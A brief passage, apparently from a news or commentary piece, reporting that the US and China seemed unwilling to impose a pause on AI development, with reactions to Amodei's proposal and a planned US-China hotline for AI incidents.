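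The US and China, the governments that matter most, both seemed unwilling to impose a pause. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two countries respond to an accident, but it would not limit what companies in either country could train.
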